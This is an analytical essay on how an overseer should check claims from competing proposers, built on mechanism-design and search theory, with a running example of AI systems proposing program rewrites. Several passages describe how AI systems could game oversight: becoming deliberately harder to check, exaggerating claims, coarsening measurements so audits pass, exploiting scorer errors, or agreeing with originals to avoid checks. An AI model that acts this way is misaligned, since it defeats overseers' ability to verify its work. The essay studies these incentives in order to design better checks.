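So far, adopting nothing has been worth 0 and every proposal has been worth at least that much, but the engineer's old program may be better than most rewrites. Ben-Porath and colleagues handle this by treating the default as one more agent with known value $R$ and zero checking cost, so its threshold is $R$. Theorem 3 still applies, and the overseer favors the default if $R$ is higher than every system's $t_i^*-c_i$.

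In the uniform example each system's threshold is 0.32, so if $R$ is 0.5, the default is the favored agent. The overseer keeps the default unless some system claims more than 0.58, which is the default's value plus the cost of a check. If one does, she checks the highest claim and adopts the proposal if the claim is true. This is the formal version of checking only claims that beat the default. With five systems, at least one claim exceeds 0.58 in 93% of rounds. If the default were worth 0.9, a claim would have to exceed 0.98, and she would check in fewer than 10% of rounds.

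If $R$ is below 0.32, the overseer never uses the default. She favors one of the systems and adopts its proposal unchecked when no rival passes the threshold. She may end up with something worse than the default in a particular round, but not on average.

The overseer can do better by favoring a default worth 0.4 over a system whose proposals average 0.5, because she can then turn down the system's poor proposals. Suppose there is only one system. If she always adopts its proposal, she averages 0.5. If she keeps the default unless the system claims more than 0.48, and checks any claim above that, she averages 0.535.

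A system's threshold is never higher than the average value of its proposals. Rewrites average −1 and the old program is worth 0, so the engineer should favor the old program however long testing takes. (The result also holds for normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit.) If a day of testing, spread over the life of the program, is worth 0.25 hours a night to her, she should test the highest claim when it is above 0.25 hours and otherwise keep the old program. This bar is much lower than the corrected bar of one hour because the model assumes there are no honest errors to allow for.

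### Which system to favor

When the default isn't good enough to be favored, the overseer has to choose which system to favor, and the formula for $t_i^*$ shows what makes a system a better choice.

| System | Range of true values (uniform) | Cost of a check | Threshold $t^*-c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Better on average | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Less risky | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
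| Costlier to check | 0 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The overseer should favor a system with better proposals. She should also favor a less risky system, because checking it would tell her less. Finally, she should favor a system that takes more resources to check, because she checks the favored system less often than the others and so saves the most by favoring the one whose checks use the most resources.

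Occasionally producing a brilliant proposal doesn't make a system more likely to be the favored one, because the threshold stays the same if the distribution changes only above $t^*$. The overseer ends up with the brilliant proposal whether she checks that system's proposal or adopts it without checking.

A favored candidate may rarely win. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which the favored candidate is worth 1 on average and takes a great deal of effort to check, while its rival is worth between 0.99 and 1.99 and takes almost no effort to check. The rival nearly always passes the threshold, so the favored candidate wins only slightly more than 1% of the time. The favored candidate still does at least as well as it would if the overseer favored its rival.

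### The advantage of being hard to check

Favoring systems that are harder to check gives every system a reason to become harder to check. In the uniform example with two identical systems, the favored system A wins 58% of rounds and B wins 42%. Suppose B makes its proposals slightly harder to evaluate, raising its checking cost from 0.08 to 0.09. Its threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.334, so the overseer should now favor B, and the percentages swap even though B's proposals are no better than before.

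A can recover its position by raising its own checking cost to 0.10, and the two systems can keep raising their costs in turn, but only the overseer loses in the long run. The table gives her average result when both systems cost the same to check.

| Cost of a check | Threshold | Overseer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.649 |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.559 |
| 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.517 |
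| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

At a cost of 0.50 she never checks, and she does no better than if she had picked a system at random.

Once a system is safely favored, making itself still harder to check may or may not help. It raises the bar for rivals but also counts against the system whenever a rival clears that bar. The derivation in the online appendix by Ben-Porath and colleagues covers two systems with the same distribution of values. The favored one gains if high values are rarer than low ones, loses if they are more common, and is unaffected if the distribution is uniform. (The main text of the article states the first two cases the wrong way round.)

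Ben-Porath and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their rule could have a worrying effect there. Checking a long, tangled rewrite might take the engineer a week, and checking a research plan might take a pilot study of several months. If she follows the rule, she is more likely to adopt an opaque proposal without checking it. Training that rewards adoption could then push systems toward proposals that are hard to evaluate, even if nobody intended it. Whether this would happen in practice is an empirical question that their model can't settle.

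A good default removes a system's incentive to make itself harder to check. A system's threshold can't exceed the average value of its proposals, so no system can become the favored agent when the default is better than its average proposal. Making itself harder to check then only raises the claim it must exceed, $R+c_i$. This protects the engineer as long as most rewrites are worse than her old program. The protection disappears when the average proposal becomes better than the default. Suppose the default is worth 0.4 and values are uniform. A system that raises the cost of checking it from 0.08 to 0.16 then becomes the favored agent. Before, it had to claim more than 0.48 and pass a check, but now the overseer adopts its proposal unchecked unless a rival makes a strong enough claim. The protection would be lost in this way if AI systems improved faster than the defaults they compete with.

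Risk also puts opaque systems at a disadvantage. Suppose the overseer can't rule out that a system's proposals do harm, so their values range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. The average is still 0.5, but even with a checking cost of 0.32, the system's threshold is only 0.07, far below the 0.32 of an ordinary system with a checking cost of 0.08. Opacity is an advantage only if the overseer remains confident about what the system usually produces, and she has little basis for that confidence if nobody has ever been able to check the system.

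Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that it may be best to modify the rule when agents can influence the cost of checking them. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues derived a suitable modification for a different reason in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022). They assume that the overseer doesn't know the distribution of true values and wants the best average result under the worst distribution she considers possible. Favored-agent mechanisms are still optimal, but the choice of favored agent and the threshold no longer depend on the cost of checking. If she knows that the values are independent and has a minimum for each agent's average value, she favors the agent with the highest minimum and uses that minimum as the threshold.

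In the two-system example, an overseer who knew only that each system averages at least 0.5 would set the threshold at 0.5, so B would have to claim more than 0.58 before she looked at A's claim. If the values were uniform, she would average 0.601 instead of 0.608, but this small loss would remove the reward for opacity. She would still subtract the cost of checking from each claim before comparing them, so a system could only improve its chances by becoming easier to check.

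## What a check proves when honest claims contain errors

The theory behind the favored-agent mechanism assumes that each system knows exactly what its proposal is worth, but the systems in the running example only have estimates. If the engineer tests the winning rewrite and it saves less than its system claimed, she doesn't know whether the system lied or made an honest error.

Economists have mostly studied costly checks and honest errors separately. The literature survey in *Audited Auctions* (2026) lists noisy verification as one topic among several in research on awards. Many models, including the one in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024), still assume that a check reveals everything the overseer wants to know. *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (Khalfan, 2023) is the closest work to the engineer's problem and covers one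 candidate with an imperfect estimate of its own value. *Sequential Information Acquisition and Optimal Search* (Khalfan and Vohra, 2024) extends it to several candidates. Neither paper covers an overseer who ranks raw claims and takes the highest at face value, so the figures for the running example below are original calculations.

How much a check proves depends on what it reveals. An audit confirms only that a system reported its own estimate faithfully, for example by comparing the claim with the system's logs. A full test reveals the true value, and a rerun gives a new measurement with its own error.

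### When every claim is already discounted

Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that their results can still hold when candidates are honestly uncertain about their value. In their interpretation, each candidate knows some facts about how it would use the award, and a check shows the overseer the same facts. If those facts don't settle what the award will bring, a candidate's "value" can mean the expected value given the facts, and the results are unchanged. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, build a model on this interpretation. Each candidate receives a signal equal to its expected value given that signal, and a check reveals the signal but not the true value.

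In the running example, the expected value given a system's estimate is the discounted claim, $-0.5+0.5V$. Suppose the systems report this number and the engineer counts each audit as a loss of 0.25 hours a night. Under the 2014 rule, she audits the highest claim if it is above 0.25 and otherwise keeps the old program. With five systems, she runs an audit in 18% of rounds. The winning rewrites save 33 minutes on average, which matches the average claim. There is no optimizer's curse because the discount already allows for the error in each claim.

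The optimizer's curse returns if the systems report raw estimates instead. The highest claim is then above 0.25 in 65% of rounds. The winner claims to save 70 minutes on average but saves only five, while each audit takes 15 minutes.

The curse also returns if a system uses the wrong prior. Suppose four systems discount correctly, but the fifth believes that its rewrites save an hour on average, when they actually lose an hour like everyone else's. Its reports are all an hour too high, so it wins 34% of rounds, compared with about 3% for each of its rivals. It also passes every audit, because it reports what it believes.

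Discounting can still leave the winner's claim wrong on average when the systems' true values or errors are related. Suppose half the variance in true values is common to all five systems, perhaps because a change in the data makes the old program easy to improve on some nights. Each system's discounted claim is still right on average, but the winner's is 14 minutes too high. A system is more likely to win when its rivals' estimates are low, and low estimates suggest a bad night for all five. This is the winner's curse of the oil auctions. If the systems instead share half the variance of their errors, the winner's discounted claim is 14 minutes too low on average. In the rerun below, errors in the checks also bring the curse back.

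Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider information that no check can reach. If an overseer rewards one report of such information over another, she invites lies, so she may as well ignore these reports. The engineer can learn from a system's logs how many hours it measured, but not how often it privately expects such rewrites to disappoint. She therefore does better to ask for the raw measurement, audit the logs and apply the discount herself, which also removes the optimistic system's advantage.

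### After a successful audit

An audit protects the engineer only against lies. When five systems report raw estimates and the highest is above 0, that claim averages 1.04 hours, but the rewrite it describes saves an average of 0.02 hours. Confirming that the system reported its estimate faithfully changes neither average, so she still has to discount the claim for the full overstatement and compare it with the corrected bar of one hour.

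A system can exploit an audit without lying. Chen and colleagues find that when there is only one candidate, it benefits most from information that is precise about poor proposals but lumps together all proposals above some cutoff. Suppose an audit takes 0.25 hours and a system can choose how to measure its rewrites. If it measures them exactly, only the 11% worth more than 0.25 hours can win. If it records only whether a rewrite is better than −0.35 hours, about 26% pass, and their average value is 0.25 hours. The system can honestly claim 0.25 hours for each of them, and an audit will confirm the claim. The engineer then installs about a quarter of the rewrites but, after subtracting the audit time, gains nothing over keeping the old program.

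Chen and colleagues prove that when there is only one candidate, the information that suits the candidate best is always the worst possible for the overseer, though this need not be true with several candidates. They also look for a rule that protects the overseer whatever the candidates know, even if their signals are correlated. The best such rule gives the award to the candidate with the highest average value. For the engineer, that means keeping the old program every night, which is safe but rules out every good rewrite.

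### A test that reveals the true value

If the engineer fully tests a rewrite and installs it only if it beats the old program, errors in the claims can't lead her to adopt a bad one. But they still make her waste time testing worthless rewrites and overlook some better ones.

With five systems, she tests the highest claim in 75% of rounds and keeps the old program after half of those tests. In one round in five, she keeps it even though at least one of the five rewrites was better. The invented round at the start is an example.

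Before the cost of testing, her rule saves an average of 15 minutes a night, compared with 21 if she knew every true value. If each test costs the equivalent of 15 minutes a night, her net gain is about three minutes.

### Requiring the claim to be true

The 2014 rule is stricter than this, because the winner gets the award only if the check confirms its claim. Taken literally, the rule would disqualify nearly every honest system, since an estimate almost never matches the true value exactly. A more lenient version accepts any proposal that is at least as good as claimed. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) uses this version in an auction among sellers of data. Honest reporting is the sellers' best strategy there if they know the quality of their data and the buyer can verify it exactly.

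If the systems don't know the value of their own proposals, even the lenient version rejects most honest winners. When errors vary as much as true values, an honest winner's claim exceeds the truth with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 83% with five systems and 95% with twenty. The engineer tests only claims above 0, and with five systems 90% of the claims tested are too high. Even with only one system, a claim above 0 is too high 88% of the time, so competition is not the only cause.

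The table compares ways of treating the highest of five claims when it is above 0. The savings don't include the cost of testing.

| What the engineer does | Rounds in which she installs a rewrite | Average saving per night |
|---|---|---|
| Installs it untested | 75% | under 1 minute |
| Tests it and installs it if it saves at least as much as claimed | 7% | 4 minutes |
| Tests it and installs it if it beats the old program | 38% | 15 minutes |
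| Does the same, but every system claims the maximum | 16% | 5 minutes |

Requiring the claim to be true rejects four out of five good rewrites that the test finds. Discounting the claims first would help, but a perfectly discounted claim is still too high half the time.

Systems that train under this rule would also stop reporting their estimates. Suppose a system with no rivals has measured a saving of three hours, which makes its expected saving one hour. It passes the test 0.2% of the time if it claims three hours, half the time if it claims one hour, and 92% of the time if it claims just above 0. A system that has measured a loss of an hour should also claim just above 0, because that gives it an 8% chance of passing instead of none. Without rivals, every system therefore makes the same claim, whatever it has measured.

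Competition pushes the claims up again, because a system has to outrank its rivals before it can pass. Each system must therefore weigh a better chance of being tested against a worse chance of passing, as a bidder at an auction weighs winning against overpaying. The rule gives systems a reason to measure more carefully, but it also favors rewrites whose savings are predictable. If two rewrites each save an hour on average, a claim of half an hour passes 98% of the time when the standard deviation of the true saving is 0.25 hours, and 76% of the time when it is 0.71 hours.

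The engineer avoids all this if she compares the rewrite with the old program instead of with what the system claimed. But then a system loses nothing by exaggerating. If it claims that its rewrite saves ten hours, she tests that rewrite, and it wins if it saves any time at all. Once every system exaggerates like this, she is testing a rewrite at random. The last row of the table shows the result, which is hardly better than requiring the claims to be true.

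She could compare the test result with the old program to decide whether to install the rewrite, and with the claim to build up a record of the system's honesty. The record has to allow for ordinary errors. On average, an honest winner with a claimed saving of one hour falls short by an hour, and one with a claimed saving of three hours falls short by two. If she wants to accuse only 5% of honest winners, she has to accept a claim of one hour even from a rewrite that makes the job up to 70 minutes slower. A single test is therefore weak evidence about honesty. If a system adds an hour to every estimate, she needs about a dozen tests of its winning rewrites for an 80% chance of noticing.

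Such a record could also help determine a system's reward. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on how the forecast compares with the outcome, so that an honest forecast is the best choice. Khalfan notes that the classic scoring rules ignore the forecaster's incentive to gather information and the cost of applying the rule. The system is also rewarded when its claim is adopted, and if it gains much more from adoption than from accuracy, it will still exaggerate.

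### A second measurement that is also noisy

Often the engineer can't learn the true value and can only time the rewrite again. Suppose her rerun gives a result $M$, which equals the true value plus a new, independent error with standard deviation $d$. She now has three pieces of evidence, namely her prior, the claim and the rerun. For normal distributions, the best estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance:

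$$\hat\mu=\frac{m/s^2+V/e^2+M/d^2}{1/s^2+1/e^2+1/d^2}.$$

If $d$ is 1, like $s$ and $e$, the estimate is the average of −1, the claim and the rerun. Suppose system B claimed that its rewrite saves 1.1 hours, and the rerun shows a saving of 0.3 hours. The expected saving is then $(-1+1.1+0.3)/3$ hours, or eight minutes.

The engineer should install a rewrite if the claimed saving and the saving measured in the rerun add up to more than one hour. If the claim is 1.1 hours, she should install the rewrite even if the rerun shows a loss of five minutes, but if the claim is 0.2 hours, the rerun must show a saving of more than 0.8 hours. With five systems, this rule saves ten minutes a night. If she ignores the claim and installs any rewrite that beats the old program in the rerun, she saves nine. A full test would save 15.

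The rerun is unbiased when she makes it, because its error did not affect which rewrite won. Bias appears when she installs only the rewrites that pass, since an error in the rewrite's favor makes a pass more likely. Among rewrites that pass by beating the old program in the rerun, the claimed saving averages 1.20 hours, the saving measured in the rerun 1.03 hours and the true saving 0.41 hours. If she discards the claim as biased and reports the rerun to her manager, she still overstates the saving by 37 minutes on average. The weighted estimate averages 0.41 hours, the same as the true saving.

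If she doesn't trust her prior enough to use the formula, she can time the installed rewrite again and report that third result, as long as the result doesn't affect her decision. Hu and Tang recommend something similar for programs that rewrite their own instructions. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the program never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

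Noise also weakens a check as a deterrent. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of an overseer who can read only a random selection of a candidate's documents. They show that if the noise is very small, a rule close to the favored-agent mechanism is close to optimal. If a check is pure noise, the overseer cannot enforce honesty, so she gives the award to the candidate with the highest average value, which is still a favored-agent mechanism, but with a threshold that nobody can reach. They say only that the range in between is more complex. The engineer's rerun falls in that range, because its errors vary as much as the rewrites do.

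Later papers have begun to fill the gap. Pereyra and Silva's *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (2023) derives the best rule for an overseer who has fewer high-quality objects than candidates and receives only a noisy signal of each candidate's quality. Ball and Kattwinkel's *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025) studies how to choose among several noisy tests. It ranks tests by how well they separate an honest claimant from others who make the same claim. If one test ranks highest for a claim, the overseer loses nothing by always using it for that claim. For instance, if a rewrite is said to be fast on large files, the engineer might run it on the largest files she has, even if that test would be a poor one for other rewrites.

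### Checking for information and checking for honesty

So far the engineer has tested the highest claim, but she can sometimes learn more by testing a different one. Suppose there is a single honest system and she can run a full test on it. The value of the test is the average amount she gains by learning the truth before she decides.

| Claim | Expected saving without a test | Value of a full test |
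|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.0 | 0.03 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

When the claimed saving is one hour, which is the corrected bar, she expects to break even if she installs the rewrite. Half the time the test shows a loss and she keeps the old program. The other half it shows a saving, which averages 0.56 hours, so the test is worth 0.28 hours on average. When the claimed saving is three hours, she would install the rewrite without a test, and testing it would rarely change her mind.

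In *Whether or Not to Open Pandora's Box*, Doval (2017) studies the same choice for someone searching through closed boxes. Taking a box unopened saves an inspection, but opening it might show that the contents are worth less than expected. If running a test is as bad for the engineer as losing three minutes a night, she should test claims between about −0.5 and 2.5 hours, reject lower ones and install higher ones untested.

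No overseer could announce this rule to systems that want to win, because they would all claim three hours. Truthfulness in the 2014 model instead requires her to check the very highest claims most often, because they win most often. She learns almost nothing about honest systems from these tests, but the systems stay honest because they might be tested.

When five systems all make honest claims, the top claim is above 2.5 hours in only 3% of rounds, so promising to test every claim that high adds very little work.

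When evaluations sometimes break, both reasons for checking favor testing the higher claims. In the earlier example, where 5% of evaluations were broken, a full test is worth 0.03 hours at a claim of 2, 0.29 at a claim of 5 and 0.36 at a claim of 8. An engineer who sees a claim of 8 knows it is almost certainly meaningless, so she has little idea what the rewrite is worth and has the most to learn from testing it.

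Khalfan works out how to balance the two reasons when there is one candidate. The candidate's information is noisy, and inspection reveals the true return. If the overseer could see the candidate's information, she would reject low signals, inspect middling ones and accept high ones without inspection. Since she can't, the best rule that still distinguishes between candidates sorts them into only two groups. She inspects every candidate with a high signal and accepts it if its true return exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. She never inspects candidates with low signals, but accepts them with a small probability so that they have no reason to claim high signals. A claim doesn't have to match the true return, and how far it lies above the cutoff between the groups makes no difference.

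In the running example with one system and a test that uses three minutes a night, an engineer who could see the system's estimate would test 36% of its rewrites and save 3.4 minutes a night after subtracting the testing time. To keep the system honest, she has to test every rewrite with a claim above about −2.4 hours, which is about 84% of them. She also has to install the others untested about once in 127 cases, because that is the chance that a rewrite right at the cutoff would pass the test. (For simplicity, she installs any tested rewrite that beats the old program, which is nearly optimal here.) She then saves 2.3 minutes a night, slightly more than the two minutes she would save by testing everything and ignoring the claims.

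The rule also occasionally requires the overseer to install a rewrite that the system proposing it admits is probably terrible, even though she will regret it. If the systems don't believe she will do this, those with poor rewrites have nothing to lose by claiming more. Khalfan shows that if the overseer can't commit to any rule in advance, the reports convey nothing, and she has to treat every candidate alike.

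With several candidates, the overseer might also have to give up ranking them. Khalfan and Vohra assume that each proposal is either good or bad, that each candidate knows the probability that its own is good, and that the overseer must inspect a proposal before adopting it. If the probabilities were public, she would inspect the most promising proposals first. When only the candidates know them, the best rule that distinguishes between candidates is to set a threshold and inspect those above it in random order. If a higher claim brought an earlier inspection, every candidate would exaggerate, because the inspection compares the proposal with the default, not with the claim. Whether the same holds for proposals with a continuous range of values, like the rewrites, remains open.

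The engineer wouldn't lose much by choosing a claim at random. Not counting the time spent on testing, she would save 12 minutes a night if she tested a random claim from those above 0, compared with 15 if she tested the highest. But this assumes that systems with estimates below 0 still report them as below 0.

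## Which claims to check, and how many

Suppose the engineer tests the rewrite with the highest claimed savings and finds that it saves only ten minutes a night. Two other systems also claimed good savings for their rewrites. She can install the one she tested or spend another day testing one of the others.

The question of how many claims to check doesn't arise in the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues. Every claim there is true and checks serve only to deter lies, so one check per round is enough. When honest claims contain errors, a check can show that the highest claim is too high, and the other claims may then be worth checking.

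### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) covers how many options a searcher should examine and in what order. The searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes and already holds a fallback reward. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible reward inside it is. She opens boxes one at a time and, when she stops, keeps the best reward she has. For the engineer, the boxes are the proposals, opening a box is a full test, and the fallback is the old program.

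Each box has an index, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. Imagine that Pandora has one closed box left and already holds a reward. If the reward is large she should stop, and if it is small she should pay to look in the box. The index is the reward at which she is indifferent. Leaving out any cost of delay, the index $z_i$ of a box with opening cost $c_i$ and contents $\mu_i$ satisfies

$$c_i = E\big[\max(\mu_i - z_i,\,0)\big].$$

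The right-hand side is the average amount by which the contents improve on a reward of $z_i$. Pandora should keep opening the closed box with the highest index until she holds a reward larger than every remaining index. Each index depends only on its own box, so it doesn't change with the number of other boxes.

The resulting order can put the option that is worth less on its own first. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two production technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At Weitzman's interest rate of 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega 19.7. The firm should still develop omega first, because a success would end the search and a failure would leave alpha available. Omega's index is about 58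 and alpha's about 56. The order matters little here, since starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9.

Changing the distribution of a box's contents below its index leaves the index unchanged, because Pandora can reject poor contents once she has seen them. A chance of very good contents raises the index, so risky proposals are good candidates for an early check.

### Five claims and a six-minute check

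Suppose the engineer counts the effort of a full test as equal to a loss of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, a night. Given a claim $V$, the true value is normal with mean $-0.5+0.5V$ and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Solving the equation puts the index half an hour above this mean, at about $0.5V$. (The figures for the running example are original calculations.) The old program is worth 0, so a proposal is worth testing only if its claim is above 0. In this case, the rule described at the start is therefore the first step of Weitzman's rule.

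Five systems, P to T, now make the claims in the table.

| System | Claim | Discounted claim | Index | Chance that she tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.4 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 100% |
| Q | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 56% |
| R | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 39% |
| S | −0.4 | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0% |
| T | −1.2 | −1.10 | −0.60 | 0% |

She tests P first. If P's rewrite saves more than 0.8 hours, she installs it and stops. If it saves less, which happens 56% of the time, testing Q is worth the time. For example, if P's rewrite saves half an hour, testing Q's saves another 12 minutes on average, twice the time the test takes. She tests R if neither P's rewrite nor Q's saves more than 0.75 hours. She never tests S or T, because the old program is better than either one's index.

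She runs just under two tests on average, for a net saving of nearly 50 minutes a night. If she tested only P, she would save 40.

This round is unusually good, since only about one in 25 has a claim as high as 2.4. Across all rounds with five systems, Weitzman's rule saves an average of about 11 minutes a night after subtracting the time spent testing, and testing only the highest claim saves 10. With twenty systems, they save 31 and 24 minutes. Further checks are worth more with more systems because the claims just below the highest are then also high.

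### Installing a rewrite without a test

Pandora must open a box before she can take its contents, but the engineer can install a rewrite untested. Doval gives each box a second number for this case, the backup value. If the best alternative is worth less than the backup value, the searcher should take the box unopened. It satisfies

$$c_i = E\big[\max(x_i - \mu_i,\,0)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is the backup value and the right-hand side is the average loss that opening the box would avoid. In the running example the backup value is half an hour below the discounted claim, which for P gives 0.2 hours. That is better than the old program, so if P had no rivals, the engineer should install its rewrite untested. She would save 42 minutes on average, compared with 40 if she tested it first. She should test it when Q and R are also available, because after a bad result she can turn to them.

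Being able to accept an option without checking it can also change the order in which to check. In Doval's example, a student is choosing between two schools, and visiting either one costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, and school B is worth 0 or 3. A has the higher index, 4 against 2.5, but he should visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, he can accept A, which is always worth at least 1, and save the cost of visiting it.

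Doval also shows that Weitzman's order still holds if all checks cost the same, the values vary around their averages in the same symmetric way, and those averages aren't too far apart. Only the last remaining option might then be worth taking unchecked. The engineer's checks meet these conditions if the claims she might test are within an hour of one another, as P's, Q's and R's are. In the round with those three, she never installs anything untested, because R's backup value is below 0. If the only promising claims were 2.4 and 2.2, she would test the rewrite with the claim of 2.4. One time in five it would turn out to be worth less than 0.1 hours, and she would then install the other one untested.

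The quality of the check matters too. Suppose she can only time a rewrite again, with an error as large as the claim's. A rerun changes her estimate much less than a full test would, so it is worth less. With the five claims in the table, she would do best to install P's rewrite untested, which would save 42 minutes on average, compared with 39 if she followed Weitzman's rule with reruns.

The threshold $t^*$ in the 2014 model equals Doval's backup value. The equation for $t^*$ has the option's average value where Weitzman's equation has the index. This difference reverses some of the recommendations, as the table shows for the four systems compared earlier, whose values are uniformly distributed.

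| System | Weitzman's index | 2014 threshold, $t^*-c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Better on average | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Less risky | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Costlier to check | 0.40 | 0.42 |

A higher average raises both Weitzman's index and the 2014 threshold, while lower risk and a higher checking cost lower the index but raise the threshold. The index ranks proposals by how much the overseer stands to gain from checking them, whereas the threshold is higher when she loses little by not checking. A system that makes its proposals harder to check therefore moves down in Weitzman's order but could become the favored agent under the 2014 rule. If the engineer may install rewrites untested, being hard to check can also help the system, because a higher checking cost raises the backup value.

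### Hundreds of candidates and a cheap score

The engineer has five proposals, but a language model can write hundreds of answers to one question. A common method is to rank them with a quick score from another model and then run a more demanding check, such as a full set of software tests, on the highest-scoring ones. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to find one correct answer using the fewest resources overall.

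If the user knows how likely an answer with each score is to pass, the best policy is a threshold. It checks an answer only if its probability of passing is above a break-even value $\tau$, which satisfies

$$c_{\text{check}}\,E\big[\max(h-\tau,\,0)\big]=\tau\,c_{\text{answer}},$$

where $h$ is an answer's probability of passing and $c_{\text{answer}}$ is the cost of generating and scoring it. The equation resembles Weitzman's, with the chance of drawing another answer taking the place of the next box. Suppose an answer costs 1 and a check costs 10. Half the answers score high and pass 40% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. The break-even probability is then one third, so the policy checks only high-scoring answers and spends 30 on average. Checking every answer would cost 49.

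In practice the user doesn't know these probabilities. ADAP, an algorithm by Dughmi and colleagues, starts with a small budget and roughly doubles it each round. In each round it generates new answers, then checks the highest-scoring of all the answers it hasn't yet checked. Its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge, provided that answers with higher scores are never less likely to pass.

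The measured results are much better than this guarantee. In tests on 27 competition math problems and 83 programming problems, with a check costing ten times as much as an answer, ADAP always found a correct answer. The cheapest fixed numbers of answers and checks that also always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on the math problems and 5.5 times as much on the programming problems. ADAP cost three to four times as much as the cheapest choice in hindsight. But it ran about 155 checks per math problem and 61 per programming problem, and the tests excluded problems for which the model had produced no correct answer. On such a problem ADAP would never stop, because it has no default to fall back on.

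The proof requires some assumption about how scores relate to correctness. Without one, Dughmi and colleagues show that a policy can be forced to incur a higher cost than the full-knowledge optimum, by a factor that grows with the cost ratio between a check and an answer. The earlier example with broken evaluations violates ADAP's assumption, because a claim of 8 was worth less than a claim of 3. Training a generator to get high scores could also violate it, since the highest-scoring answers could become the ones that best exploit the scoring model's mistakes. The analysis doesn't cover this case, because it treats the relation between score and correctness as fixed for each question.

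### Exaggeration brings earlier checks

Unlike Weitzman's boxes, the systems can influence their own indices. Suppose Q claims a saving of 2.6 hours instead of its honest 1.6. The engineer then calculates an index of 1.3 for Q and tests its rewrite before P's. Q's chance of having its rewrite installed rises from 22% to 28%. The test still reveals the true saving, so Q gains only in rounds where its rewrite is good enough to end the search before the engineer reaches a better one.

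A system with a poor estimate gains relatively more by exaggerating. If S honestly claims −0.4, the engineer never tests its rewrite, but if S claims 2.6, she tests the rewrite first and it wins about 3% of the time. In the other 97% of cases, she spends six minutes a night on a test she would otherwise have skipped.

Disqualifying every system whose claim proves false would stop this, but it would rule out most honest systems too. The engineer could instead use the long-run record of each system's errors described earlier, or check claims in Khalfan and Vohra's random order. The random order gives up some of the saving from Weitzman's order, but it removes the reward for making the largest claim.

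### Winners are a biased sample

Checks also produce information for later rounds. A record built only from winning claims can mislead the engineer about how reliable a particular system is, just as it can about the prior.

Suppose one of five systems times its rewrites on a slow machine, so its claims are an hour too low on average. The other four are unbiased, and the engineer tests the highest claim if it is above 0. She tests the slow-machine system in about 4.5% of rounds, compared with 16% for each of the others. Its claim is highest only when some other error has pushed it far upward, so its tested claims are on average 24 minutes too high. This makes the system appear to exaggerate. If she marks its claims down further, she will test it even less often and get even less evidence that she is wrong.

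The remedy suggested earlier for a record of winners, fitting a line to the tested claims and their results, would be slow here. She would get about one result every three weeks for this system. She would get none for claims below 0, so she would have to assume that the line continues there.

Testing some losers at random solves the problem. Nine random tests of the system's rewrites would estimate its average error to within about 20 minutes (one standard error), so a bias of an hour would be clear. A system can't obtain or avoid a random test by changing its claim. To combine these tests with those of the winners, she has to weight them. If she tests every winner and gives each loser a one-in-20 chance of being tested, each tested loser counts 20 times.

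If the winner always comes up for a test, these extra tests take a little over a minute a night on average, about a tenth of the time Weitzman's rule saves with five systems. At that rate she would need about six months to collect nine random tests of one system, so she might test losers more often at first or pool results from systems that use the same timing method.

An overseer can also learn about other claims in the same round from one test, which Weitzman's model excludes by assuming independent boxes. Suppose half the error variance is common to all the systems. If P's rewrite, claimed to save 2.4 hours, saves nothing, the expected saving from Q's rewrite is minus seven minutes. If P's rewrite saves 1.4 hours, the shared error is probably smaller, and Q's expected saving is ten minutes. The index formula doesn't account for this. Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't readily generalize,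 but Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that rules based on reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning processes.

### Checking to choose and checking to learn

Sometimes the overseer needs to know only which system to use, not how reliable each one is. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, study a team that can release an AI analyst's original answers or those of one of several AI reviewers that have read the originals. The team must make the same choice for the whole batch, and it pays for each verified answer, or key.

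The team can save money by buying keys only where they could change the choice. Suppose two reviewers answer four questions, one with A, B, A, D and the other with A, C, B, D. The questions they agree on can't affect which reviewer is better. If the key to question 2 is B, the first reviewer leads by one, and question 3 could at most produce a tie, so the team can choose the first reviewer after buying one key. In general, the team can add up the most that each rival could still gain on the leader from the unbought keys, and stop when no rival could finish ahead by more than a chosen margin.

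This guarantee holds whatever the remaining keys turn out to be. It also doesn't depend on honesty, because the answers are already fixed when the audit starts. But it covers only that batch. If reviewers learned that the team mostly checks disagreements, they could avoid checks on later batches by agreeing with the original.

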